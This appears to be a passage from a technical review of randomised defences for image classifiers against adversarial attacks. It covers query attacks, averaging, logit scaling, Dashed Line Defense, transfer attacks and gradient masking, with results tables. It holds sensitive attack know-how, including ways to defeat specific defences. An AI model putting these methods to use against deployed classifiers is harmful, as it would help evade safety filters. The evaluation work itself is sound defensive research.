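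$$h_\nu(x) = f(x+\mu u+\nu v_1)-f(x+\nu v_2),$$

with two separate draws of noise. If $f$ is nearly linear around the image, this is approximately

$$\mu\,\nabla f\cdot u \;+\; \nu\,\nabla f\cdot(v_1-v_2).$$

The first term is the change that the attacker wants to measure, and its typical size is $\mu\|\nabla f\|_2$. The second term is the error, with a typical size of $\sqrt2\,\nu\|\nabla f\|_2$. The steepness of the network cancels when one is divided by the other, so the quality of the measurement depends only on the ratio $\nu/\mu$. For random Gaussian directions, the measured difference has the wrong sign with probability

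$$\frac1\pi\arctan\!\Big(\sqrt2\,\frac{\nu}{\mu}\Big).$$

The chance that a comparison misleads the attacker is 4.5% when the noise is a tenth of the attacker's step, 30% when the two are equal, and 49%, almost the same as a coin toss, when the noise is twenty times the step. The noise probably affects Square Attack less than this calculation suggests, because a solid patch tends to change the score more than a random pattern of the same size.

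The formula also shows that the attacker's easiest response is to take larger steps. Qin and colleagues found that noise of 0.01 gave almost no protection against NES when the attacker's step was also 0.01. They criticise earlier work, including that of Byun and colleagues, for ignoring this response and so overestimating the protection from small noise. But larger steps measure the slope less accurately because the network is not linear. On ImageNet, increasing the step from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8% and that of Bandit from 5.0% to 25.7%. The defender therefore wants noise larger than the largest step that still works, which was about 0.01 for the gradient estimators.

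Larger noise also reduces accuracy more. Byun and colleagues measured an ImageNet network's accuracy at 76.13% without noise, 75.47% with noise of 0.01 and 73.91% with noise of 0.02. The accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 network fell further, from 91.34% to 90.57% and 87.56% at the same noise levels.

### What the three theorems prove

Qin and colleagues support their defence with three theorems, but all three give lower bounds on how well the attacker can do, and a defender needs an upper bound.

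The first theorem concerns gradient estimation. It assumes that $f$ has a maximum steepness $L_0$, and it bounds the squared length of the gradient at the points that the attack visits. Since the attacker is trying to reach a low point, where the gradient vanishes, a large value means that the search has not settled. After $Q+1$ steps, the average is at most

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{Q+1}}\Big(\frac{\nu}{\mu}+\frac{\sqrt2}{2}\Big),$$

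where $C$ depends on the dimension, the steepness and the budget. The number of queries that guarantees a given level therefore grows with the square of the bracket. Compared with no noise, it is about six times as large when $\nu=\mu$ and about 860 times as large when $\nu=20\mu$. These are numbers of queries that suffice, and the attacker may need far fewer. Nor does settling at a low point mean that the margin there is negative.

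The second theorem covers an attacker who repeats each comparison $M$ times and averages. Some terms of the bound shrink as $M$ grows, but one proportional to $\nu^4d^3/\mu^2$ remains even with unlimited repeats. Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging can help the attacker only to a limited extent. This conclusion does not follow, because an attacker with unlimited repeats learns the average score

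$$f_\nu(x) = \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[f(x+\nu v)\big]$$

exactly and can attack it as if there were no noise. Averaging never makes a function steeper, so the first theorem applies to $f_\nu$ with the noise set to zero, and its bound no longer contains the ratio $\nu/\mu$. The remaining term in the second theorem comes from the method of proof. What the noise costs this attacker is extra queries.

For random search, the third theorem bounds the probability that noise reverses the sign of a comparison:

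$$P\big(\mathrm{sign}\,h(x)\ne\mathrm{sign}\,h_\nu(x)\big)\le\frac{2L_0\,\nu\sqrt d}{|h(x)|}.$$

Qin and colleagues approximate $|h(x)|$ as the steepness times the step length, about $L_0\mu\sqrt d$. The bound then becomes $2\nu/\mu$, which reaches 1 when the noise is half the attacker's step. The bound is uninformative for larger noise, where the defence is supposed to work.

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) point out in *Dashed Line Defense* that the analysis needed lower bounds but obtained only upper bounds. The evidence that the ratio $\nu/\mu$ matters comes instead from the nearly linear case and from experiments by Qin and colleagues, in which failure rates generally rose with the ratio.

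### Training the network to bear more noise

A network loses less accuracy to answer-time noise if it has already trained on noisy images. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned existing networks on images with Gaussian noise, for 50 epochs in the case of their own networks, and then raised the answer-time noise from 0.02 to 0.05. The purpose of noise training here, unlike before, is to let the defender corrupt the attacker's measurements more without giving honest users many wrong answers.

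The table shows how often each attack failed within 10,000 queries on a large CIFAR-10 network. The attackers could change each pixel value by up to 0.05, except in SimBA, which had an L2 budget of 1. They knew about the noise, and they chose the step size and the number of repeats (one, five or ten) that worked best. All figures are percentages.

| | No defence | Noise fine-tuning | Answer-time noise | Fine-tuning and answer-time noise | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and answer-time noise |
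|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 96.60 | 91.72 | 93.60 | 92.40 | 89.48 | 87.40 |
| Square Attack | 2.0 | 6.1 | 11.6 | 37.8 | 49.9 | 73.0 |
| SignHunter | 3.0 | 2.7 | 22.6 | 40.7 | 47.6 | 73.7 |
| NES | 1.0 | 40.7 | 5.0 | 51.6 | 80.7 | 84.2 |
| ZO-signSGD | 6.0 | 54.4 | 14.3 | 73.0 | 86.2 | 92.3 |
| Bandit | 3.0 | 11.6 | 47.8 | 84.1 | 62.3 | 89.1 |
| SimBA | 4.0 | 39.5 | 54.9 | 86.3 | 63.5 | 91.2 |
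| ECO (random search) | 0.0 | 6.7 | 68.8 | 87.2 | 48.4 | 91.1 |

Fine-tuning and answer-time noise work much better together than either does alone. Fine-tuning alone stopped NES on 40.7% of images, but Square Attack succeeded on 93.9%, so nearly every image still had an adversarial example within the budget. The noise makes these examples harder to find.

Fine-tuning with answer-time noise beat adversarial training against Bandit, SimBA and ECO, and the network was about three percentage points more accurate. But an attacker can choose the most effective method, so the lowest attack failure rate for each defence matters most. This was 37.8% for fine-tuning with noise and 47.6% for adversarial training. Adding noise to the adversarially trained network raised its lowest failure rate to 73.0% and lowered its accuracy by about two points. The two defences combine well because adversarial training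 removes some adversarial examples and noise hides some of those that remain.

Noise compares better on ImageNet, where adversarial training costs more accuracy. The undefended network was 74.90% accurate, compared with 71.15% for fine-tuning with answer-time noise and 61.60% for adversarial training. Noise with fine-tuning gave better protection against four of the seven attacks:

- Bandit failed on 60.3% of images, compared with 41.6% for adversarial training.
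- SignHunter failed on 34.8%, compared with 28.9%.
- SimBA failed on 76.2%, compared with 65.1%.
- ECO failed on 70.2%, compared with 20.0%.

Square Attack was the most successful attack in both cases, failing on 14.6% of images with noise and 15.9% with adversarial training. The noisy network was therefore nearly as well protected against it, and was almost ten percentage points more accurate. Both defenses were still weak. Even combining them stopped Square Attack on only 38.6% of images, and the combined network's accuracy was 58.15%.

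### Averaging within a query budget

To see what the averaging attack costs, suppose that a helpful change lowers the margin by 0.01, and that noise gives each measured difference a standard deviation of 0.05. A single comparison then has the right sign only 58% of the time. The mean of $n$ comparisons has a standard deviation of $0.05/\sqrt n$, so for the change to stand out by two standard deviations the attacker needs

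$$n = \Big(\frac{2\times0.05}{0.01}\Big)^2 = 100$$

repeats. Each repeat takes two queries, one for the changed image and one for the current image. A budget of 10,000 queries therefore pays for 50 such comparisons instead of 5,000.

Attackers do not need to be this certain. Ten repeats already raise the chance of the right sign to 74%, and a search can still succeed after some wrong decisions. Qin and colleagues tested whether an attacker gains more from making comparisons reliable than from making additional ones, using noise of 0.02 and a fixed total of 10,000 queries. The table gives the percentage of images on which each attack failed.

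| Attack | CIFAR-10, no averaging | CIFAR-10, ten repeats | ImageNet, no averaging | ImageNet, ten repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 30.1 | 12.1 | 35.3 | 17.1 |
| SignHunter | 36.7 | 19.1 | 53.2 | 43.1 |
| SimBA | 65.0 | 39.6 | 89.1 | 86.9 |
| Bandit | 69.6 | 54.3 | 60.4 | 49.0 |
| NES | 48.4 | 44.3 | 76.2 | 78.1 |
| ZO-signSGD | 49.3 | 42.1 | 82.5 | 86.1 |
| ECO | 72.0 | 79.3 | 66.6 | 69.2 |

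Averaging the answers to repeated queries helped Square Attack most, more than halving its failures on both datasets. Square Attack is a random search, so one misleading answer can make it keep a change that sets the attack back, and averaging makes this less likely. NES and ZO-signSGD gained much less, and did worse on ImageNet than without the repeats, because they already average over many random directions. Querying a new direction reduces the effect of the defender's noise as much as repeating a query does, and also provides new information about the gradient. Qin and colleagues add that repeats leave fewer queries for moving the image.

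NES did somewhat better when the attacker got ten times as many queries along with the ten repeats, failing on 34.2% of CIFAR-10 images and 69.1% of ImageNet images. Its step in these tests was only 0.001, a twentieth of the noise level. With the step size and number of repeats tuned, NES failed on only 5.0% of CIFAR-10 images at the same noise level, though possibly on a different network. Step size probably matters more than averaging in attacks that estimate gradients.

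Byun and colleagues argue that averaging has another drawback for the attacker, because the mean score under noise may differ from the score without noise. Their example is the function $F(x)=x^\top x$, whose average under noise of strength $\sigma$ exceeds its true value by $d\sigma^2$. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph and noise of 0.01, the excess is about 15. This excess is the same at every point, though, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one average from another. For a neural network, the difference varies from point to point and will not cancel completely. Even so, the average under noise is a sensible quantity to attack, because the system the attacker wants to fool always answers with noise.

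### Noise in the inner layers and in the scores

Later defences are designed to confuse the attacker more while changing fewer answers. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) compares several of them. Randomised feature defence (Hung-Quang and colleagues, ICLR 2024) adds noise to the output of an inner layer, preferably the last one before the class scores. The defender must tune the strength of the noise for each network, and the best values Dashtbani and colleagues found ranged from 0.35 to 3.0. Boundary defence, from 2022, adds noise to the final scores.

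Random logit scaling, the method that Dashtbani and colleagues propose, multiplies all the logits by one random number $m$. Logits are the raw class scores from which a network computes probabilities. If two classes have probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$, scaling changes their ratio to

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'} = \Big(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\Big)^m.$$

With two classes at 80% and 20%, a factor of 0.5 lowers the top probability to 67%, and a factor of 3 raises it to 98.5%. The order of the classes never changes, so the defence does not reduce accuracy, but it makes the reported confidence less trustworthy. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 2.7 percentage points to between 4.0 and 4.5.

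Dashtbani and colleagues tested all these defences against Square Attack on a CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The table shows the percentage of images on which the attack failed.

| Defence | Accuracy lost (points) | No averaging | Ten repeats | 25 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise of 0.02 | 3.44 | 20.98 | 25.83 | 5.06 |
| Randomised features | 0.64 | 29.06 | 28.41 | 15.11 |
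| Boundary defence | 0.44 | 33.81 | 30.09 | 12.82 |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 40.15 | 44.52 | 37.55 |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 56.95 | 57.47 | 24.27 |

Randomised features protected better than input noise and reduced accuracy much less. Logit scaling protected best. Ten repeats made little difference once they counted toward the attacker's query limit. With 25 repeats, input noise gave almost no protection, and the wider version of logit scaling lost more than half of its protection. With 50 or 100 repeats, the attack failed on 26% to 30% of images for both versions of logit scaling.

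The sudden change between ten and 25 repeats calls for some caution because Dashtbani and colleagues used a different set of test images for the larger numbers of repeats. Other settings may have differed too, since successful attacks against most of the defences took fewer queries with 25 repeats than with ten. The researchers acknowledge that enough repeated observations can remove the effect of the randomness, but argue that the extra queries require more resources and make an attack easier to detect.

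Averaging may not even be the best attack on logit scaling. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the scaled logits and knows how the defence works, except for the value of $m$. Since $m$ multiplies every logit, it cancels from any ratio of differences. If the true logits are 4, 2 and 0, then

$$\frac{4m-2m}{4m-0} = 0.5$$

for every $m$. An attacker could therefore divide the margin by the spread of the logits and search on the result, which contains no noise at all. Their informed attacker only averages, so their results do not show how the defence would stand up to this.

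### Misleading scores without randomness

Averaging has no effect on a defence that always gives the same answer to the same image. Such a defence must distort the scores in a way an informed attacker cannot exploit. Adversarial Attack on Attackers, a defence from 2022, made the reported margin rise and fall in waves as the true margin fell. Dashtbani et al. and Fu et al. each found the same counter-attack, which reverses the search direction whenever progress stops. In Dashtbani et al.'s tests, this raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.80% to 81.42%.

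Fu and colleagues designed Dashed Line Defense to resist that counter-attack. It divides the true margin into intervals of length $\tau$ and each interval into narrow stripes. In alternate stripes the reported margin follows one of two lines. If $r$ is the distance of the true margin above the bottom of its interval, the reported distance is

$$h\tau+(1-h)\,r \quad\text{(upper line)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad h\tau-h\,r \quad\text{(lower line)}.$$

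With their settings of $\tau=6$ and $h=0.3$, a true margin of 3.0 falls on the upper line, and the defence returns 3.9. A slightly better image for the attacker, with a true margin of 2.8, falls on the lower line and returns 0.96, so the attacker accepts it. Further improvements then look worse to the attacker, because true margins of 2.6 and 2.5 return 1.02 and 3.55. The attacker is stuck until a single change takes the margin out of the interval. Reversing the search does not help for long, because the two lines then exchange roles.

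For a version that chooses between the lines at random, Fu and colleagues prove a result of the kind that a defender needs. Suppose that the true margin starts at $\tau$ or higher, that one step changes it by less than $e$, and that the defence uses the upper line with probability $p$. An attacker who always follows the reported score then succeeds with probability at most

$$p^{\lfloor(\tau-e)/e\rfloor},$$

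even with unlimited queries. With $\tau=6$, $p=0.5$ and $e=0.5$, this is about one in 2,000. In the experiments, though, the ordinary Square Attack succeeded against this version on 29.8% of images with one ImageNet network. The theorem's assumptions evidently fail for many images.

They tested four tactics, each with 2,500 queries: the ordinary attack, reversing, occasionally accepting a worse image, and simulated annealing, which accepts worse images less and less often. Under the most damaging tactic for each defence, the network kept 60.9% accuracy with Dashed Line Defense, 53.1% with input noise of 0.02 and 36.8% with the wave-shaped defence. None of the tactics used averaging, so the 53.1% for input noise may be too high.

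Simulated annealing worked best against Dashed Line Defense, but it wastes many queries. Even an undefended network kept 58.1% accuracy against it, only 2.8 points below the defended one. An attack that avoids the traps with fewer wasted queries could therefore do much more damage.

The formulas suggest that an attacker who knows $\tau$ and $h$ can calculate the true margin from a single answer. In every interval, the upper line gives reports at least $h\tau$ above the bottom and the lower line gives reports at most that far above it, so the attacker can tell which line the defence used. For example, a reported margin of 0.96 is below $h\tau=1.8$, so it comes from the lower line and the true margin is $(1.8-0.96)/0.3=2.8$. The defence therefore depends on keeping these two fixed numbers secret, and the tests did not include an attacker who knew them.

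In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) argue that random noise only scatters the attacker's measurements around the true gradient, so a determined attacker can remove it by averaging. Their defence, gradient confusion, adds a fixed error that averaging cannot remove. For each query, it computes how the network's scores respond to the pixel values. It then looks for a nearby set of probabilities, with the same top class, whose changes will point the attacker in a wrong direction. The defence requires access to the network's weights and makes each answer take about 15% longer.

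Javeri and colleagues prove that, for small steps, the chance of misleading a random search is at least about the angle between the true and reported gradients divided by 180 degrees. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle stayed between about 25 and 28 degrees during Square Attack, which corresponds to an error in about 15% of comparisons. Random noise can cause errors more often than that, but unlike gradient confusion, its errors change when the attacker repeats a query.

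With only 1,000 queries, Square Attack failed on 69% of CIFAR-10 images against gradient confusion, 53% against logit scaling and 19% against input noise of 0.01. Javeri and colleagues also tried two informed attacks on an ImageNet transformer, one that averaged ten answers and one that reversed direction. Both were less successful against gradient confusion than the ordinary Square Attack, which succeeded on 33.8% of images. Averaging was certain to do badly because nine out of every ten answers gave the attacker no new information. Against logit scaling, averaging succeeded on 36.2%, but repeating each query ten times severely limited the attacker, since 1,000 queries then covered only 100 distinct images. Gradient confusion did slightly better in this comparison, but neither informed attack was specific to it.

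### Attackers who see only the label

Label-only attacks usually start from a heavily altered image that the network already misclassifies, then move it towards the original while keeping the answer wrong. To do this, they stay close to the decision boundary and estimate its position and direction from many labels.

Noise on the input interferes with this because a small random shift near the boundary can change the label. Byun and colleagues note that several attacks locate the boundary by binary search, which halves an interval after each answer. One wrong label can make the search discard the half that contains the boundary. They tested four label-only and four score-based attacks and report that small noise defends effectively against both kinds.

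The attacker can repeat queries here too and take a majority vote. If the image's distance from a flat boundary equals one standard deviation of the noise, a single label is wrong 16% of the time and the majority of nine labels is wrong 0.7% of the time. The number of repeats needed rises quickly as the image gets closer to the boundary.

Logit scaling, Dashed Line Defense and gradient confusion all preserve the winning class, so they don't reduce accuracy, but they also don't protect against label-only attacks. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their own method, as do Dashtbani and colleagues, who add that label-only attacks need thousands of queries where the best score-based ones need dozens. A defence that only distorts scores can therefore slow an attacker down, but one with enough queries can ignore the scores. Noise on the input or in the inner layers can change the label,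 so it can disrupt both kinds of attack, though it also makes the answers somewhat worse for honest users.

### Detecting repeated queries

Every attack in this group sends many similar images, and averaging out the noise means sending the same image repeatedly. A service can store past queries and flag an account whose new queries are too similar to its earlier ones. Fu and colleagues note that such detection limits how many queries an attacker can make, so it strengthens any defence that increases the number of queries an attack needs.

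Qin and colleagues point out that an attacker can leave long intervals between malicious queries, so a service that tries to detect them must store a long query history and compare every new image with it. A service that adds noise to each answer does not need to store this history or distinguish attackers from honest users.

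## Attackers who work offline, on a copy or on the model itself

An attacker who sends no queries gives the service no query history to inspect and takes no measurements that noise added at answer time could corrupt. The attacker works on their own computer, using a surrogate or, if they have the weights, the model itself. When the attack is developed on a surrogate, noise helps only if it makes the target behave differently from the surrogate. An attacker with full access can run the whole defence, including the noise, as often as necessary.

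### Attacks that carry over from a surrogate

An attacker can build a surrogate without queries by training a network on public data similar to the target's, or can download one. An attacker who can send some queries first can use the target's answers as training labels. *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) describes how Papernot and colleagues did this in 2017. They generated synthetic inputs, collected labels for them from online deep-learning services, trained a local network on the labeled inputs and used it to compute attacks that also fooled the services.

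Such attacks carry over because networks trained for the same task tend to be sensitive to similar changes, and even a loose similarity is enough. Suppose the target's boundary is flat and lies at distance $r$ from the input, and the surrogate's gradient makes an angle $\varphi$ with the shortest route to it. An attacker who follows the surrogate's gradient crosses the boundary after a distance of $r/\cos\varphi$. If the cosine is only 0.2, the change has to be five times as long as the shortest one that works. A random change to a CIFAR-10 image typically has to be about 55 times as long, so even a poor surrogate removes most of the difference in length between a random change and the shortest one.

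The attack succeeds more often if the attacker makes a larger change, attacks several surrogates at once, or uses a surrogate that resembles the target. Chernyak and colleagues' networks, for example, were least accurate against attacks built on surrogates trained on fixed noise like their own. If an adversarially trained network keeps 45% accuracy against the best full-access attack, no attack built on a surrogate can reduce its accuracy below 45% within the same limit on the size of the change.

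### Choosing at random among secret networks

A defender can also try to make the target unlike any surrogate by training many networks and picking one at random for each answer. *Breaking Transferability* tested this with small networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The attacker received one network from a pool of ten and attacked it with the Carlini–Wagner method, aiming for a particular wrong class. The defender then answered with a random pick from the same pool, or with a majority vote of all ten. In a variant that needed less training, the defender trained one network and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to its weights.

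The Carlini–Wagner attack has a confidence setting, the margin by which the wrong class must win on the surrogate. With this set to zero, the attack stops as soon as the wrong class wins. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with figures from *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*.

| Network that answers | Confidence 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
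| The attacked network itself | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Random pick from ten | 81.6 | 78.9 | 72.9 | 58.9 |
| Majority vote of ten | 87.3 | 84.5 | 79.2 | 63.7 |
| Attacked network with weight noise | 69.7 | 8.9 | 0.2 | 7.1 |
| Mean L2 length of the attack | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 1.15 |

A single network was about 84% accurate without an attack, so attacks that barely succeeded on one network rarely fooled another. The random choice did not contribute to this, because a single fixed network that the attacker had never seen would have done equally well. Picking at random also adds the risk of picking the network that the attacker holds. In one test with a pool of 20, mean accuracy was 70.8% with a standard deviation of 23.6 points, which is what one gets if nine runs averaged 78.7% and the tenth picked the attacked network and scored zero. The runs with ten networks in the table evidently had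 no such collision. Over many answers, a pool of ten would pick the attacked network one time in ten, which would lower the 81.6% to about 73%.

Weight noise protected the network only against the shortest attacks. The noise shifts the decision boundary slightly, which undoes a change that barely crosses it. Lengthening the change from 0.33 to 0.51 cut accuracy from 69.7% to 8.9%. The majority vote did best at every setting, and it uses no randomness once the networks are trained.

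The same experiments included ensemble adversarial training, a method by Tramèr and colleagues that trains a network on attacks computed against other networks. It scored roughly zero, and the researchers concluded that their random methods were superior. The comparison was uneven because the attacker had full access to the retrained network, whereas nine networks in the random pool were secret. Tramèr and colleagues had claimed protection only against attackers without access to the model, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

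With equal secrecy, training on other networks' attacks protects better than secrecy alone once the attacker makes larger changes. At confidence 0, a random pick from ten retrained networks kept 80.1% accuracy, compared with 81.6% for ordinary networks. At confidence 20, the figures were 64.0% and 58.9%, although these attacks were also longer (1.61 against 1.15). Under the strongest untargeted per-pixel attack, which accepts any wrong answer, the retrained pool kept 72.8% on CIFAR-10 and the ordinary pool 56.8%. On traffic signs, the figures were 78.4% and 54.6%.

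The absolute accuracies in the per-pixel tests are probably too high, because the attack was weak. With full access to an undefended network and a budget of 0.03, it still left the network at 37.8% accuracy. Robey and colleagues' PGD attack left their undefended network at about 1% with nearly the same budget.

Attacks transferred more easily between the traffic-sign networks. Picking one of ten networks at random gave only 73.5% accuracy at confidence 0, compared with 96.1% without an attack. The researchers attribute this to a smaller spread among the networks' weights. But a defender has to test attacks directly to know whether they transfer. Weight spread is a doubtful guide because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights a great deal without changing its answers.

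### Gradient masking

An attacker who has the model's weights can compute gradients through the defence, and so does not need an attack that transfers from another model. Some defences withstand such attacks through gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but following the gradients no longer leads to them. Athalye and colleagues found three causes. A defence may contain a step without a useful gradient, such as rounding. It may run a computation so long that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit. Or it may use random noise, so that a gradient computed for one draw of the noise is wrong for the next.

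Averaging deals with the noise. If the defence applies a random transformation $t$ before the classifier $f$, the attacker wants the gradient of the average output, and this equals the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

At each iteration, the attacker draws $k$ transformations, computes a gradient through each and adjusts the image along the mean gradient. The attacker does not need to know which transformation the defender will draw, because the resulting image fools the model under most draws. When a step of the defence has no useful gradient, Athalye and colleagues run the real defence forwards but replace that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the step barely changes the image, the approximation can leave the image unchanged.

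They tried these attacks on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. The inventors of all nine had claimed that their defences withstood attackers with full access. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets the inventors had set. The table compares accuracy in the original tests with accuracy under the new attacks.

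| Defence | Random? | Original test | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Yes | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Dropping pixels or replacing patches (ImageNet) | Yes | over 60% | 0% |
| Coarse "thermometer" coding of pixel values (CIFAR-10) | No | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer coding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | No | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which repairs images with a generative model (CIFAR-10) | No | 46% | 9% |

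The paper that introduced random resizing and padding called an attack over many random patterns "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged over the patterns and made the classifier choose their target class on every image, even when they required success on all ten random draws. Stochastic activation pruning, another randomised defence, switches off a random selection of a network's inner units for each answer. Its original evaluation used an attack with a single gradient step. An attack that averaged ten gradients per step reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% with a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to zero with a budget of 0.031.

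Athalye and colleagues ran the same tests on Mądry and colleagues' method of adversarial training and could not refute the claims made for it. The method kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Adding thermometer coding lowered its accuracy to 30%, because the network then trained against an attack that the coding had weakened.

Athalye and colleagues also object to defining a limited attacker by computing power. They write that robustness has not increased if attacking one model takes a second and attacking an equally fragile one takes ten. They reject artificial limits such as a cap of a few thousand attack steps. The objection is convincing when a defence multiplies the computation needed by a small factor. Averaging ten gradients, for example, makes an attack take ten times as much computation, which an attacker can easily manage for one image. The objection is weaker against a defence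 that multiplies the computation by millions, but none of these defences came close to that.

### Standard attacks with more steps

Against many randomised defences, the attacker does not need to average gradients. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) begins with a defence that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. On 1,000 ImageNet images, an attack with ten PGD steps, averaging five gradients at each step, succeeded every time. So did an attack with 50 steps and one gradient per step, which takes the same amount of computation.

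They then repeated earlier successful attacks on five published defences, switching off the averaging and changing only settings such as the number and size of the steps. The attacks succeeded on every image against random resizing and padding, with 200 gradient computations per image instead of the original 30,000, and against activation pruning, with 500 instead of 5,000. Against the other three defences, the attacks succeeded on 96.1% to 99.0% of images. When the steps are small, the image hardly changes from one step to the next, so successive gradients are computed at nearly the same point with fresh noise, and adding them works like averaging.

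These results matter for attackers with little skill, because someone who has never heard of averaging can run ordinary PGD with smaller steps for longer. Attacking a defence that includes operations without gradients still takes some expertise, since Gao and colleagues kept the earlier attack code that handles them.

### Stronger randomness

Later defences used much more randomness. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), from 2019, applies many image operations in random order with random settings, and its inventors reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defences. They tested it with an attack that computed gradients through small networks trained to imitate each operation. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence on Imagenette, where it was 88.1% accurate without an attack, and compared versions of the attack with the same budget of 16/255. Accuracy fell to 52.3% when the attack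 used the imitations, 36.5% when it ignored the operations in computing gradients, and 25.2% when it used exact gradients wherever an operation had them. The imitations were poor because each of their output pixels could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, and an operation like cropping moves pixels much farther.

To be fair to the idea, Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest such defence they could. They chose from 33 operations, used only operations with gradients and let an automatic search tune the settings. The usual averaging attack left this version with 70.8% accuracy. Their own attack, which left 6.3%, made three changes:

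- It averaged the class scores over the transformed copies before computing the loss, instead of averaging the losses.
- It gave more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, a technique from research on transfer attacks.
- It combined several kinds of momentum, so that each step also depended on earlier gradients.

Momentum strengthened the attack most. Used alone with the ordinary loss, it left the model with 23% accuracy, while the other two changes without momentum left it with 51%. Attacks were generally stronger when their gradients varied less from one random draw to the next.

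AutoAttack did so badly against this defence because it usually stops working on an image at the first wrong answer. One wrong answer is enough to show that the attack works on a fixed model, but a random model may give a wrong answer by chance and classify the same image correctly on the next draw.

This defence does increase the computation an attack needs. Ten PGD steps come close to the best known result on ordinary models, but here accuracy kept falling for more than 1,000 steps. Each step used ten transformed copies, so the attack needed over 10,000 gradient computations per image. However, the expertise was needed only once, because Sitawarin and colleagues published their code.

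Adversarial training still protects models better. The next table shows Sitawarin and colleagues' comparison, with accuracy in per cent. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy against robustness.

| Defence | Imagenette, no attack | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random transformations | 89.0 | 6.3 | 81.1 | 29.9 |
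| Random transformations and adversarial training | 88.8 | 8.7 | 80.7 | 41.3 |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 78.3 | 37.1 | 81.9 | 45.3 |
| Adversarial training (TRADES) | 87.4 | 33.2 | 81.3 | 46.9 |

On CIFAR-10, random transformations reduced accuracy as much as adversarial training did and protected less. On Imagenette, accuracy was less than two points lower with TRADES than with random transformations, and robustness was five times as high. Combining the two approaches hardly helped on Imagenette, probably because the 50-step attack used in training was too weak to find the harmful changes.

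### Robustness and steady answers

Noise strong enough to disrupt an attack also disrupts honest users, so the defender usually trains the model to cope with it. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection, because an attacker can ignore the noise if the model gives the same answer regardless of it.

They prove this in a small example. Each input is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. The undefended classifier predicts the class from the input's sign. The defence adds Gaussian noise with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the attacker may move the input by up to $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.5$ and $\sigma=1$, their formulas give the following results.

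| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Correct answers that survive the attack | All inputs correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise, classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Noise, adjusted, vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column, where the noise helps at first but helps less as the classifier becomes steadier. A vote over many draws of the noise makes the classifier identical to the undefended one. In the last column, the noise lowers the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right under attack. The apparent robustness in the third column comes from leaving out inputs that the defended classifier already gets wrong without an attack. Gao and colleagues report the same trade-off on photographs, where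 robustness fell after they fine-tuned a model on images transformed by the defence.

By contrast, fine-tuning strengthened Qin and colleagues' defence against query attackers. The findings are compatible because fine-tuning allowed stronger noise, which hampers an attacker with few queries more than one who can compute as many gradients as they need. In slides on the work, Gao similarly calls random pre-processing unpromising but notes that it still makes black-box attacks harder.

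### Attackers who try again

Randomness can also make a model easier to attack. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who submits the same input repeatedly and needs only one wrong answer, such as someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter. The attacker needs only the label, not gradients or scores.

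If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.1, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65.$$

If a randomized model has an independent 10% chance of error each time it receives an input, an attacker who keeps resubmitting that input has an 88% chance of causing at least one error within 20 attempts, and a 99.5% chance within 50. A deterministic model with the same average accuracy would fail on one input in ten and keep answering the other nine correctly, however often the attacker resubmitted them.

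How much retrying helps an attacker depends on how the model's failures are spread across inputs. If a random model is right on an input with probability $p$, it is right $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. When every input has a 10% failure rate, this falls far below $p$ as $N$ grows. But if the model always fails on one input in ten and never on the rest, retrying gains the attacker nothing. Averaged over all inputs, a random model under retries is never more accurate than a version whose noise the defender draws once and keeps.

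Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on randomised smoothing, using 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image. At every number of votes they tried, including the usual 100, the random version did worse against a persistent attacker than a version with fixed noise. Using more votes reduces the damage because it leaves fewer images with an uncertain answer.

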